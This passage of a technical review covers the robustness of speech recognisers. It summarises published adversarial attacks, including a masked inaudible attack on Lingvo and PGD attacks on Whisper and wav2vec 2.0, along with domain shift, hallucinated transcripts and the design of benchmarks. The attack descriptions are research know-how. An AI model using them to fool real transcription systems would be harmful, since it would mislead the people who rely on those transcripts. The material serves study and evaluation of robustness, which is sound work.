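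Qin and colleagues tried to solve both problems. Their target was Lingvo, an attention-based encoder-decoder with a WER of 4.47% on their clean LibriSpeech recordings. To hide the perturbation, they used auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. From the clean recording they computed a masking threshold θ(k), the level below which a listener should not hear an added sound at frequency k. The attack then minimised

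L(x + δ, t) + α · mean over k of max( p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0 )

where p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k. The second term is zero wherever the perturbation stays below the threshold. The search first found a small perturbation that produced the target sentence, then dropped the max-norm limit and moved the perturbation under the threshold. Whenever the attack was succeeding, the algorithm raised α to put more weight on inaudibility.

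The attack made Lingvo output the attacker's target sentence for all 1,000 recordings, with each target about as long as the original sentence. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without an error.

The researchers tested audibility with 80 people recruited online, who listened through headphones. Different groups answered three questions about clean recordings, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked attack.

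| Listeners' answers | Clean | Carlini and Wagner | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Chose the clean recording as more natural in a pair | 50% (chance) | 82% | 66% |
| Judged the recording identical to the clean one | 85% | 24% | 76% |

So someone who hears only the attacked recording is unlikely to notice anything, although some of the perturbations are audible when it is compared directly with the original. The test also shows that SNR is a limited measure of audibility, because masking can hide a perturbation that is not especially quiet.

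Both Carlini and Wagner's attack and the masked attack had a success rate of 0% in simulated rooms, because echoes altered the fitted perturbation. Qin and colleagues therefore drew a random simulated room at each step of the search, so that the perturbation had to work in many rooms. On 100 recordings in rooms that the search had not used, the success rate rose to between 63% and 65%, but listeners reported noise in every response. Adding the masking term worked for 81% of these examples. It lowered the success rate to about 50%, and listeners still reported noise in 83% of responses, compared with 6% for clean speech.

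These attacks were audible because the limit on the perturbation's size was loose. Qin and colleagues raised the max-norm limit by 300 or 400 units, presumably steps of the 16-bit format. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 1,640 steps, a perturbation of 300 steps at every sample would give an SNR of only 15 dB. They acknowledge that their examples did not fully work over the air in real rooms.

### Attacks on widely used open models

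Nafez and colleagues ran untargeted white-box attacks on four multilingual models. They used about four hours of recordings in each of three languages from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The attack was a 50-step version of PGD that uses momentum and halves its step size when the loss stops rising. The table gives WER before and after the attack at 27 dB.

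| Model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.3 → 118.1% | 22.2 → 147.9% | 38.4 → 164.2% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 13.4 → 128.0% | 16.9 → 158.6% | 37.2 → 158.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large XLSR | 18.8 → 102.0% | 30.0 → 117.2% | 35.0 → 124.9% |
| MMS-1B | 12.9 → 104.7% | 19.8 → 171.0% | 34.1 → 136.4% |

Ordinary noise did far less damage, even when it was louder. Babble (overlapping background voices) at an SNR of 15 dB has about 16 times the power of these perturbations, but on Polish it raised the WER of fine-tuned versions of three of the models by only 3.3 to 10.4 points.

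Nafez and colleagues measured audibility with programs rather than listeners. One program, which predicts intelligibility, scored the attacked Polish recordings 0.97 out of 1. Another, PESQ, rated their quality 3.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5. The team attributes the lower quality score mainly to hiss in the pauses between words, which a listener might faintly hear. "Barely audible" fairly describes these perturbations, but they are probably easier to notice than Qin and colleagues' masked ones.

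The two Whisper models and the two CTC models fail in different ways. Whisper's decoder takes its own previous output as input, so one wrong word can lead to more. Under attack, it may repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. Someone reading only the transcript would have no sign that anything went wrong.

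A CTC model has no such feedback and often breaks words into misspelt fragments. Nafez and colleagues describe its errors as mainly substitutions and deletions. Those cannot fully explain MMS-1B's WER of 171% in Portuguese, which requires at least 71 inserted words for every 100 reference words. Differences between WERs above 100% are weak evidence of which model is more robust, since all of these transcripts are practically useless.

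An attacker doesn't always need access to the deployed model, because perturbations computed on a public model also work on private fine-tuned versions of it. But all four models date from 2024 or earlier and none uses a large language model as its decoder, so the results don't show how well the newest designs on the Open ASR Leaderboard would resist the same attack.

### Adversarial results in Speech Robust Bench

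Shah and colleagues also used white-box attacks and tested a larger set of models in English. Their per-recording attack is untargeted PGD, with the perturbation's L2 norm limited to 40, 30, 20 or 10 dB below that of the speech. The scores are averages over these four levels, so they include the 10 dB perturbations, which have a third of the speech's norm and which anyone would hear.

The table gives WER degradation in percentage points. The mean covers LibriSpeech and TEDLIUM, a collection of TED talks, where scores for both exist. Canary, an Nvidia encoder-decoder, has a per-recording score only for LibriSpeech, and the two Parakeet models have no published split. HuBERT is a self-supervised model similar to wav2vec 2.0.

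| Model | Output design | Per-recording, mean | LibriSpeech | TEDLIUM | Universal, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 31.1 | 44.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| HuBERT XL | CTC | 36.8 | 54.4 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | CTC | 41.0 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 7.0 |
| Whisper large-v2 | Encoder-decoder | 53.6 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 6.2 |
| Whisper medium | Encoder-decoder | 56.6 | 51.9 | 61.3 | 3.7 |
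| Canary 1B | Encoder-decoder | 61.7 | 61.7 | – | 14.8 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | Transducer | 69.1 | – | – | 10.9 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 71.2 | – | – | 8.4 |
| Whisper base | Encoder-decoder | 88.5 | 96.7 | 80.3 | 2.7 |

Universal perturbations did much less damage than per-recording attacks, and the models ranked differently under them, so a single ranking by "adversarial robustness" would be misleading. Wav2vec 2.0 large degraded least under per-recording attacks and most under universal ones, while Whisper base showed the opposite pattern.

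Universal attacks are bound to be somewhat weak because one perturbation has to disrupt every sentence, and the procedure may have weakened them further. The search uses the peak of each recording to convert the SNR into a limit on the perturbation, but the test scales the perturbation by its power. Speech peaks are well above the RMS level, so the search can settle on a perturbation considerably louder than the one tested, and the quieter copy may not work as well.

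### Possible reasons for the reversed ranking

Splitting the results by dataset helps explain why wav2vec 2.0 large ranks last of these nine models under natural disturbances but first under per-recording attacks. On LibriSpeech, wav2vec 2.0 large and Whisper large-v2 are almost equal under attack, at 44.3 and 43.6 points. Nearly all of the gap between their means comes from TEDLIUM.

The same pattern appears in all six wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models fine-tuned on LibriSpeech that Shah and colleagues tested. Under attack, their WER rises by 44 to 61 points on LibriSpeech but by only 14 to 24 on TEDLIUM. Higher clean WER on TEDLIUM does not fully explain the smaller rise, because the attacked WER of wav2vec 2.0 large is also lower there, at about 34% compared with 47% on LibriSpeech.

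A CTC output design is unlikely by itself to explain why some models withstand adversarial noise better than others. Shah and colleagues found that CTC models as a group degraded least, but most of that group consists of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models, so the comparison does not isolate CTC. The two Parakeet models allow a more controlled comparison because they have the same family and size but different output designs. Parakeet CTC degraded by 71.2 points, slightly more than the transducer's 69.1. DeepSpeech, an older CTC model, also did poorly, degrading by 62.9 points on LibriSpeech and 51.5 on TEDLIUM.

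Self-supervised pre-training on untranscribed speech could also make the encoder less sensitive to small changes. Yet MMS-1B, which has both this pre-training and a CTC output, lost 44.6 points on LibriSpeech and 53.1 on TEDLIUM, so it did not show the unusual resistance on TEDLIUM. In Spanish, a large wav2vec 2.0 model lost 71.0 points and Whisper large-v2 lost 65.0. More training audio did not help on LibriSpeech either, where wav2vec 2.0 large, with 960 hours, did better than two versions with 60,000 hours or more. Because these models also differ in other ways, a proper test would attack the same architecture trained with and without pre-training, which the benchmark does not do.

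The attack may also have worked poorly on some models. PGD follows the gradient, and if the gradient is close to zero or changes erratically, the search can stall even though a damaging perturbation exists within the budget. The measured degradation is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. This would fit the odd result that models fine-tuned on audiobooks resist attacks better on talks, where they are less accurate without an attack. It also fits the finding of Nafez and colleagues, whose attack raised the WER of a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model above 100% at 27 dB, although the comparison is only suggestive because the model and languages differ.

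Researchers could check this by running the attack on TEDLIUM with more steps, several random starting points and other loss functions. If WER kept rising, the original search was too weak. Nafez and colleagues compared several attack algorithms, but they attacked defended models using perturbations computed on the public originals, so their results don't show whether the search was too weak for wav2vec 2.0 large.

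There is better evidence that model size influences robustness to per-recording attacks, though it doesn't explain the reversal. On LibriSpeech, the degradation falls as Whisper models get larger, from 96.7 points for base to 71.1 for small, 51.9 for medium and 43.6 for large-v2. These models share a design and training data, so size is the most obvious difference between them.

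## Why do recognisers that do well on one kind of speech fail on another?

A recogniser learns whatever patterns lower the loss on its training corpus, including some that exist only there, so it can fail on new speech even when nobody has altered the audio. In one comparison, a model with a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's cleaner test set averaged 29.3% on 13 other English test sets. Larger and more varied training data have narrowed this gap considerably, but tests published in 2026 still find large drops in accuracy in commercial systems, especially on children's speech, conversation and very short utterances.

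### The components of domain shift

The AMI corpus has recordings of the same meetings from headsets and from a distant microphone, so comparing them isolates the effect of room and microphone fairly well. Radford and colleagues measured a WER of 16.9% for Whisper large-v2 on the headset recordings and 36.4% on the distant ones. The distant microphone picks up more echo, more noise and more of the other people talking.

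Accent and age change the sound of the speech itself. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on a new benchmark called WildASR, and the WERs on English-speaking children ranged from 18.2% to 29.4%. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 21.7% on the real children but only 3.7% on synthetic childlike voices speaking the same transcripts, so the choice of words was not the main difficulty. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation. An unfamiliar accent can raise the WER even more. Shah and colleagues found that Nvidia's Canary 1B had the lowest WER of six models on Spanish audiobooks, at 3.2%, but its WER rose by 205 points on accented Spanish.

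People who speak freely hesitate, restart sentences and run words together. The seven systems in WildASR had an average word error rate of 4.1% on read English and 19.9% on English conversation, with no disturbance added to either. The two sets of recordings also differ in topic and equipment, so speaking style does not account for the whole gap.

Recognisers have trouble with words that are rare or absent in their training text. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, used a language model to sort the errors of 20 recognisers into types. Excluding invented text, errors of sound were the most common type in most datasets, but errors of language were more common in medical consultations, probably because of the specialised terms. One model transcribed "probably i i had asthma" as "What about Erasmus?"

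Transcription conventions can raise WER even if the recogniser identified every word correctly. Radford and colleagues found that some reference transcripts separate contractions with a space. If the reference is "I do n't know" and the system returns "I don't know", the WER is 50%. A normaliser can fix this, but repetitions are harder to handle. If the reference for a meeting is "I I think we we should go" and the system returns "I think we should go", the two missing words count as deletions and the WER is 28.6%, even though many readers would prefer the system's transcript.

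### What a model learns from a single corpus

An acoustic encoder can fail on new speech because a cue that is useful in one corpus may be missing in another. Traditional telephone audio has 8,000 samples per second, so it contains nothing above 4 kHz. In an 80-band log-mel spectrogram that extends to 8 kHz, roughly 20 bands lie above that limit. A model trained on audiobooks can use these bands to tell "s" from "f", but they are empty on a phone call. A model trained only on phone calls never learns to use them.

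The decoder learns which words tend to follow each other in the training transcripts. Consider a recogniser choosing between two words A and B for the audio X. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

P(A | X) / P(B | X) = [ P(X | A) / P(X | B) ] × [ P(A) / P(B) ]

The odds that a speaker said word A rather than word B are the product of two factors, how much better the sound fits A and how much more common A is in that context. Suppose a doctor says "statin", and the sound fits "statin" three times as well as "satin". If "satin" is ten times as common in that context in the training text, the odds for "statin" are 3 × 1/10 = 0.3, and the recogniser outputs "satin". End-to-end models do not compute the two factors separately, but training moves their output towards the product. When noise or distortion hides the sound, the first factor approaches 1, and the output depends mainly on word frequencies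 in the training text.

In one extreme case, early versions of Whisper learned to add speakers' names to transcripts because many captions on the internet include them. The names were plausible but almost always wrong, because half a minute of audio seldom reveals who is speaking. Radford and colleagues, who developed Whisper, stopped this by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without speaker names.

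### Transfer between corpora

To measure how well the same design transfers between corpora, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues at Facebook trained one CTC architecture with 270 million parameters on each of five English corpora and then on all five together (*Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, 2020). The table gives WER without a language model. The telephone column is a validation set and the others are test sets.

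| Training corpus | Hours | Wall Street Journal, read aloud | TED talks | Common Voice | LibriSpeech, cleaner | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 82 | 11.7% | 42.1% | 78.0% | 32.7% | 78.3% |
| TED-LIUM | 452 | 9.9% | 7.9% | 36.7% | 12.4% | 32.1% |
| Common Voice | 693 | 9.7% | 47.0% | 15.4% | 36.3% | 49.2% |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 7.9% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 2.7% | 36.6% |
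| Switchboard and Fisher (telephone) | 2,300 | 9.5% | 12.4% | 50.7% | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| All five | 4,500 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 2.5% | 10.7% |

The LibriSpeech model made more than 13 times as many errors per word on telephone calls as on audiobooks. Loudness cannot be the cause, because the front end scaled every recording's features to zero mean and unit variance.

Training on the same domain as the test set was not always enough for good accuracy. The model trained on the Wall Street Journal corpus did worst of the six on that corpus's test set, presumably because it had only 82 hours of training speech. Likhomanenko and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of a corpus's domain from the effect of its size.

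The Common Voice model did surprisingly badly on other corpora, considering how many speakers and microphones its training data contain. One reason may be that it learned to handle only short clips. Its training clips last 5.7 seconds on average and vary little in length. Its WER was 47.0% on TED's test recordings, which average 8.1 seconds, and 68.5% on TED's validation recordings, which average 11.3 seconds. The LibriSpeech model, which was trained on longer recordings, had nearly equal WERs of 13.0% and 13.6% on the same two sets.

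Adding a language model gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from vocabulary and phrasing. A language model of newspaper text lowered the LibriSpeech model's WER on the Wall Street Journal from 7.9% to 3.5%. On phone calls, a language model of telephone conversation lowered the LibriSpeech model's WER from 36.6% to 28.3% and the telephone-trained model's from 12.0% to 10.4%, so the gap between the two narrowed from 24.6 to 17.9 points. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the sound and style of the calls. However, a language model can only choose among words that the acoustic model gives some probability, so this comparison may understate the effect of vocabulary and phrasing.

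Training on all five corpora gave the lowest WER in every column, so covering more kinds of speech did not make the model worse on any of them. But the combined set had about twice as much data as the largest single corpus, so the same might not hold if the amount of data were fixed.

Likhomanenko and colleagues then examined which public test sets best predict accuracy on Facebook's collection of social media videos. The TED test set was the best single predictor, with an r² of 0.9, and Common Voice was the worst, with 0.2. LibriSpeech's cleaner set received no weight in a regression on all the test sets, although that regression was fitted to only six models.

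### Untranscribed speech from the target domain

Many of the same researchers next studied self-supervised models, whose pre-training and fine-tuning data can come from different domains. In pre-training, wav2vec 2.0 hides parts of a recording and learns to tell the correct sound unit for each hidden part from 100 wrong ones.

In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) varied the pre-training data while keeping the total at 450 hours. They fine-tuned the models on ten hours of either TED talks or audiobooks and tested them on LibriSpeech's harder validation set.

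| Share of audiobooks in pre-training (rest TED talks) | WER after fine-tuning on TED talks | WER after fine-tuning on audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.06% | 16.08% |
| 25% | 15.97% | 12.61% |
| 50% | 14.46% | 11.52% |
| 75% | 14.15% | 11.00% |
| 100% | 15.74% | 10.75% |

With the amount of data fixed, using speech more like the test speech improved results a lot, and most of the gain came from the first quarter of similar speech. For TED talks, removing all TED speech from pre-training made the result slightly worse again. Pre-training seems to need some speech from the domain later used for fine-tuning.

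Their main result is for telephone calls. A model trained only on transcribed audiobooks, without pre-training, had a WER of 27.5%. A larger model, pre-trained on audiobooks, Common Voice and untranscribed phone calls and then fine-tuned on the same transcribed audiobooks, had a WER of 13.0%. Fine-tuning the larger model on transcribed phone calls instead gave 7.7%. By this measure, pre-training closed 73% of the gap between 27.5% and 7.7%, and it closed 66% and 72% of the equivalent gaps on two other telephone test sets.

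Those percentages include the general benefit of pre-training, so they overstate what the phone calls contributed. The smaller models allow a fairer comparison. A model pre-trained on TED talks and audiobooks and fine-tuned on ten hours of audiobooks had a WER of 28.9% on phone calls. Adding untranscribed calls to pre-training lowered it to 16.9%, and fine-tuning on ten hours of transcribed calls lowered it further to 10.8%. The untranscribed calls closed about two thirds of this gap too, though they also increased the amount of audio.

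Since the transcripts stayed the same, the improvement must have come mainly from the acoustic side. But Hsu and colleagues used a language model from the target domain in every test, which removes part of the vocabulary problem. Losses should be larger without such a model.

### Two models with the same LibriSpeech score

Radford and colleagues instead trained Whisper directly on captioned audio from the internet. They compared Whisper large-v2 with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, which they chose because its WER on that corpus was closest to Whisper's. Whisper was not trained on any of these corpora's training sets.

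| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 large | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, cleaner | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Wall Street Journal | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Common Voice | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard (telephone) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| AMI, headset | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 sets, without LibriSpeech cleaner | 29.3% | 12.8% |

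The comparison measures effective robustness, a concept that Radford and colleagues took from Taori and colleagues (2020). It is accuracy on other datasets beyond what accuracy on a reference dataset predicts. In terms of WER,

effective robustness = f(r) − w

where r is the model's WER on the reference dataset, w is its average WER elsewhere, and f(r) is the average WER elsewhere of ordinary models that also score r on the reference. Properly, f is a curve fitted to many models. If the wav2vec 2.0 model alone stands in for it, Whisper's effective robustness is 29.3 − 12.8 = 16.5 points. Measured dataset by dataset, Whisper made on average 55.2% fewer errors.

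Models trained on LibriSpeech that matched a human transcriber on that dataset made about twice as many errors as that person on other datasets. Radford and colleagues think this is because the test measures different abilities in people and models. The models had trained on hundreds of hours of audiobook recordings, whereas the person had no specific training on them. An error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on other datasets.

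### Explanations for the gain from large-scale training

Whisper differs from the LibriSpeech models in several ways at once, and researchers disagree about which matters most. One possible factor is the quantity of training data. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized Whisper models on subsets of their collection and averaged the WER over 12 English datasets. The average WER was 30.5% with 3,405 hours, 14.4% with 13,621, 10.9% with 54,486 and 9.9% with all 681,070. More data always helped, but the last twelvefold increase lowered WER by only one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit, or that English WER was approaching the human level. The smaller subsets probably contain fewer kinds of speech, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of quantity.

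There is also good evidence that diverse training data helps. On the noisier of Facebook's video test sets, the model trained on 452 hours of TED talks had a WER of 32.0%, compared with 37.6% for the model trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. The model trained on all five corpora had a WER of 22.4%, close to the 19.1% of one trained on 5,000 hours of such videos. Hsu and colleagues also tested speeches from the European Parliament, which none of their models had been trained on. After fine-tuning on audiobooks, WER was 16.7 to 24.7% with one pre-training corpus, 14.4 to 16.7% with two and 15.4% with three. Adding a second corpus usually helped and adding a third made little difference, but here too each added corpus also increased the amount of audio.

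Shah and colleagues instead emphasise model size. They fitted lines to the WER degradation of about twenty models and found that models with more parameters degraded less, while the hours of training data had only a minor influence. Larger models were also more robust within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, but not within HuBERT.

This correlation covers only a few model families, and size varies along with design, year of release and type of data. Counting hours also treats captioned and untranscribed audio as equivalent, which they may not be. The trend has clear exceptions. Whisper base (74 million parameters) and wav2vec 2.0 large (about 300 million) have almost equal clean WERs, but Whisper base degraded less on average under non-adversarial disturbances, with a score adjusted for sound quality of 33.6 compared with 42.4. The smallest Whisper, with 39 million parameters,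 did about as well outside LibriSpeech as the best LibriSpeech models that Radford and colleagues tested. Size probably determines how much a model gains from varied data, but it can't replace that data.

Whisper may also do well because some test recordings were in its training data. Radford and colleagues removed transcripts that overlapped with TED-LIUM, the test set they considered most at risk, but describe no such check for the others. OpenAI has not released the training audio, so outsiders cannot check for overlap. Still, overlap is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because Whisper made 61.9% fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0 on TED-LIUM, more than its average advantage.

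### WildASR and current systems

WildASR, a 2026 benchmark from the company Boson AI, covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It divides domain shift into changes in the environment, the speaker and the language used. All its source audio is real speech. It tests seven systems, all from 2025 or earlier: Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Nova 2 and Scribe V1.

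For the environment axis, Tay and colleagues altered both read speech and conversation without changing the words. The table gives English WER. A "noise gap" is a 0.2- or 0.4-second burst of steady noise inserted between stretches of speech, three or five times per recording. After clipping, the researchers restored the original loudness.

| Condition | Read speech, mean | Read speech, median | Conversation, mean |
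|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.1% | 3.6% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 5.1% | 31.9% |
| Distant microphone | 15.8% | 6.5% | 26.0% |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 10.4% | 4.2% | 20.5% |
| Mobile codec (GSM) | 5.2% | 4.3% | 22.9% |
| Noise gaps | 6.7% | 5.5% | 87.6% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 8.5% | 30.6% |

Judging by the medians, most systems handle altered read English well. Each high mean is due to one system. Nova 2 had a WER of 71.0% with a distant microphone, and Qwen2-Audio had 48.3% with the landline codec.

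In conversation, however, noise gaps raised the mean WER to 87.6% in English, even though they add at most two seconds of noise and cover no words. The character error rate, which counts characters instead of words, reached 138.7% in Japanese and 140.5% in Korean but only 24.9% in Chinese. Outliers may distort these means as well, because Tay and colleagues give each system's results for conversation only as averages over the four languages. The problem isn't confined to weak systems, since Gemini 3 Pro's error rate averaged 3.8% over the four languages on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps.

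On the speaker axis, WERs were at most 6.8% for English accents and older English speakers. The results in Chinese were far worse. On regional varieties of Mandarin, Qwen2-Audio had a character error rate of 7.5%, and the other six systems had between 37.9% and 62.5%. The tests differ in difficulty, so these results don't necessarily mean that the systems are less robust in Chinese. The English accents include Canadian and Australian. The older English speakers are anyone over 50, while the older Chinese speakers come from a corpus of conversations among the very old.

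Human annotators had an average error rate of 4.7% on a sample of WildASR, so the speech is mostly intelligible.

### Invented text

Recognisers sometimes output fluent text that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. WER measures this poorly because it counts a harmless misspelling the same as an invented word. Atwany and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o mini compare each transcript with its reference and decide whether the transcript contained a hallucination. The hallucination error rate is the share of recordings whose transcripts contain one.

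They also measured how far each dataset is from LibriSpeech, using the distance between the average internal representations of the two. This distance correlated at 0.91 with the hallucination error rate. The correlation is based on only a few datasets, and speech that is far from audiobooks also tends to be harder in other ways. But the result fits the account of the decoder above, in which text patterns from training fill in when the sound is unfamiliar. For example, Whisper large-v3 transcribed "ripped ocean jumper", recorded in a home, as "Thank you."

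WildASR's language axis tests recognisers on recordings that give them little audio to work with. On English utterances of fewer than six words, WER was between 38.7% and 73.9%. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, since one wrong word in a two-word utterance gives a WER of 50%. But hallucination rates on the same recordings were also high, at 20.5% to 38.5%. When Tay and colleagues cut English sentences off midway, the systems hallucinated in 6.1% to 12.4% of recordings. One recording ended after "so Putin took the", and a system continued with an invented sentence about the West.

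Recognisers built on large language models did not consistently hallucinate more than Whisper. On the English sentences cut off midway, Qwen2-Audio hallucinated in 6.1% of recordings, Gemini 3 Pro in 6.7% and Whisper in 7.7%. On short utterances, the rates were 20.5% for GPT-4o Transcribe, 21.4% for Whisper and 27.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Systems of this type have failures of their own. One responded to a recording of the word "Yeah" by apologising that it could not listen to audio files. Their accuracy can also depend on how the user words the request. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded instructions to transcribe the same recordings. The WER hardly changed for English, but for Chinese children's speech the error rate had a standard deviation of 46.1 points across the ten wordings.

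## Which benchmarks measure robustness, and what do they leave out?

Robustness benchmarks follow two designs. The first averages a recogniser's WER over existing recordings from many settings, which measures accuracy on natural speech but doesn't show what caused the errors. The second adds known disturbances to clean speech and measures how much the WER rises. The two designs can rank the same models quite differently. None of the benchmarks below tests whether a recogniser remains accurate on quieter speech or after an ordinary change of volume.

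### Collections of natural datasets

*ESB* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2022) combines eight public English datasets into the End-to-end Speech Benchmark. They are LibriSpeech, Common Voice, TED-LIUM and AMI; VoxPopuli, which contains speeches in the European Parliament; SPGISpeech and Earnings-22, which contain company earnings calls; and GigaSpeech, which mixes audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. Switchboard's telephone calls and the noisy CHiME-4 recordings are optional because they cost money, and do not count towards the score.

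In ESB, a system must use the same architecture, training procedure and text processing on every dataset. Developers may train on any data except the test recordings, whose transcripts the organisers withhold. Errors in capitalisation and punctuation count, and each punctuation mark is scored as a word. If the reference is "Yes, I agree." and the system returns "yes I agree", there are three errors in five words, a word error rate (WER) of 60%. The ESB score is the unweighted average WER over the eight datasets, after averaging LibriSpeech's two test sets.

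These rules allow a developer to train a separate copy of the model on each dataset, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their five baseline systems. ESB therefore measures whether one training recipe works in many domains when transcribed speech from each domain is available. This is an easier test than the domain shift in the previous section, where the model had no such speech.

A fine-tuned Whisper medium had the best ESB score, 10.6%, followed by a transducer with 11.0% and three wav2vec 2.0 systems with 13.7 to 17.8%. The five systems rank similarly on LibriSpeech and ESB, with a rank correlation of 0.8 in Gandhi and colleagues' own figures, although they write that LibriSpeech results do not correlate with the ESB score. The differences are smaller on LibriSpeech, where the best and worst systems are 0.9 points apart on the cleaner test set, compared with 7.2 points on ESB.

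The Open ASR Leaderboard, which Hugging Face launched in September 2023, reuses most of these datasets. It leaves out Common Voice and lists LibriSpeech's two test sets separately, so LibriSpeech makes up a quarter of the average instead of an eighth. It also removes punctuation and capitals before scoring. The maintainers don't fine-tune the models they test, but Srivastav and colleagues describe no rule against training on the matching training sets. A model can therefore get a low average error rate by being robust to new domains or by having trained on data from these ones.

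Separate tracks cover five other European languages and English recordings longer than 30 seconds. Recording length alone can change how models compare. In March 2026, Nvidia's Canary Qwen 2.5B had an average WER of 5.63% on short recordings, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3, but both had 11.2% on the long-form track.

In May 2026, the leaderboard added about 30 hours of private test recordings from two data companies. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes them as read and conversational English in American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian accents. The default average excludes them, but users can include them to see how the ranking changes. For these recordings, the site publishes only group averages, such as all conversational or all non-American speech, so that developers cannot tune a model to a single set. A tab added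 later, "Benchmark fitting", reports how far each model has adapted to the public test sets.

### Controlled disturbance of clean speech

Shah and colleagues presented Speech Robust Bench at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It applies 114 disturbances to LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, TED talks and Spanish audiobooks. The disturbances include noise, room echo, changes of speed and pitch, filters, synthetic voices and the adversarial attacks covered earlier. Most types have four severity levels. The table gives the mildest and strongest levels for some types, with a difficulty score explained below.

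| Disturbance | Mildest | Strongest | Difficulty, mildest | Difficulty, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 30 dB SNR | 0 dB SNR | 52.4 | 100.9 |
| Simulated room, time for echoes to die away | 0.27 s | 1.33 s | 50.3 | 68.0 |
| Treble boost, gain setting | 10 | 50 | 11.6 | 62.4 |
| Slower playback | 0.875× | 0.5× | 50.7 | 72.7 |
| Low-pass filter | 4 kHz | 500 Hz | 33.1 | 78.0 |

For each disturbance, Shah and colleagues compute the WER degradation from clean and disturbed copies of the same recordings. The benchmark also includes natural recordings of accents, meetings and dinner parties, which have no undisturbed versions, so the researchers subtract the WER on audiobooks instead. This difference measures domain shift, but as with the comparison of AMI and LibriSpeech in the first section, some of the gap exists because meetings are harder to transcribe.

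### The normalised score

A plain average of WER degradation depends mostly on the harshest conditions, where every model makes many errors. Shah and colleagues therefore divide each degradation by an estimate of how badly the disturbance damages the sound:

normalised degradation = 100 × WER degradation / D

D is the difficulty score in the table above. It averages the damage estimates from PESQ and DNSMOS, the two programs used for the gain test, after rescaling them to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The definition doesn't include the factor of 100, but the published scores appear to use it. For example, Canary 1B's rise of 205 points on accented Spanish has a normalised score of 700, which fits a D of about 29.

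Suppose two invented models, A and B, are tested with the mildest treble boost and the strongest white noise.

| | Treble boost (D = 11.6) | White noise (D = 100.9) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, WER degradation | 2 | 30 | 16.0 |
| Model B, WER degradation | 5 | 24 | 14.5 |
| Model A, normalised | 17.2 | 29.7 | 23.5 |
| Model B, normalised | 43.1 | 23.8 | 33.4 |

Model B is more robust by the plain average, but model A is more robust by the normalised average. After normalisation, one extra point of WER under the treble boost counts as much as 8.7 points in the noise. This weighting makes sense because failing on barely altered speech is a more surprising weakness than failing in loud static.

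However, the exact weights are somewhat arbitrary. If the researchers had rescaled the scores to a mean of 100 instead of 50, the ratio would have been 2.4 instead of 8.7. The two programs can also disagree strongly. DNSMOS gives the slightest slowing of the speech a damage score of 17.6, while PESQ gives it 85.7, almost the same as white noise at 0 dB. PESQ compares the altered recording with the original, so it presumably penalises the change in timing, which hardly bothers a listener. As a result, errors on slightly slowed speech count for less than they should.

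### The case of Canary 1B

When Shah and colleagues ran their tests, Nvidia's Canary 1B was first on the Open ASR Leaderboard and Whisper large was tenth. On Speech Robust Bench, Whisper large-v2 came first and Canary fifth. Apart from clean WER, the figures in the table are normalised degradation. The average includes four categories that the table omits.

| Model | Clean WER | Natural noise | Special effects | Room acoustics | Accents | Distant microphone | Average |
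|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 4.2 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 41.8 | 15.4 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0% | 4.2 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 4.4 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
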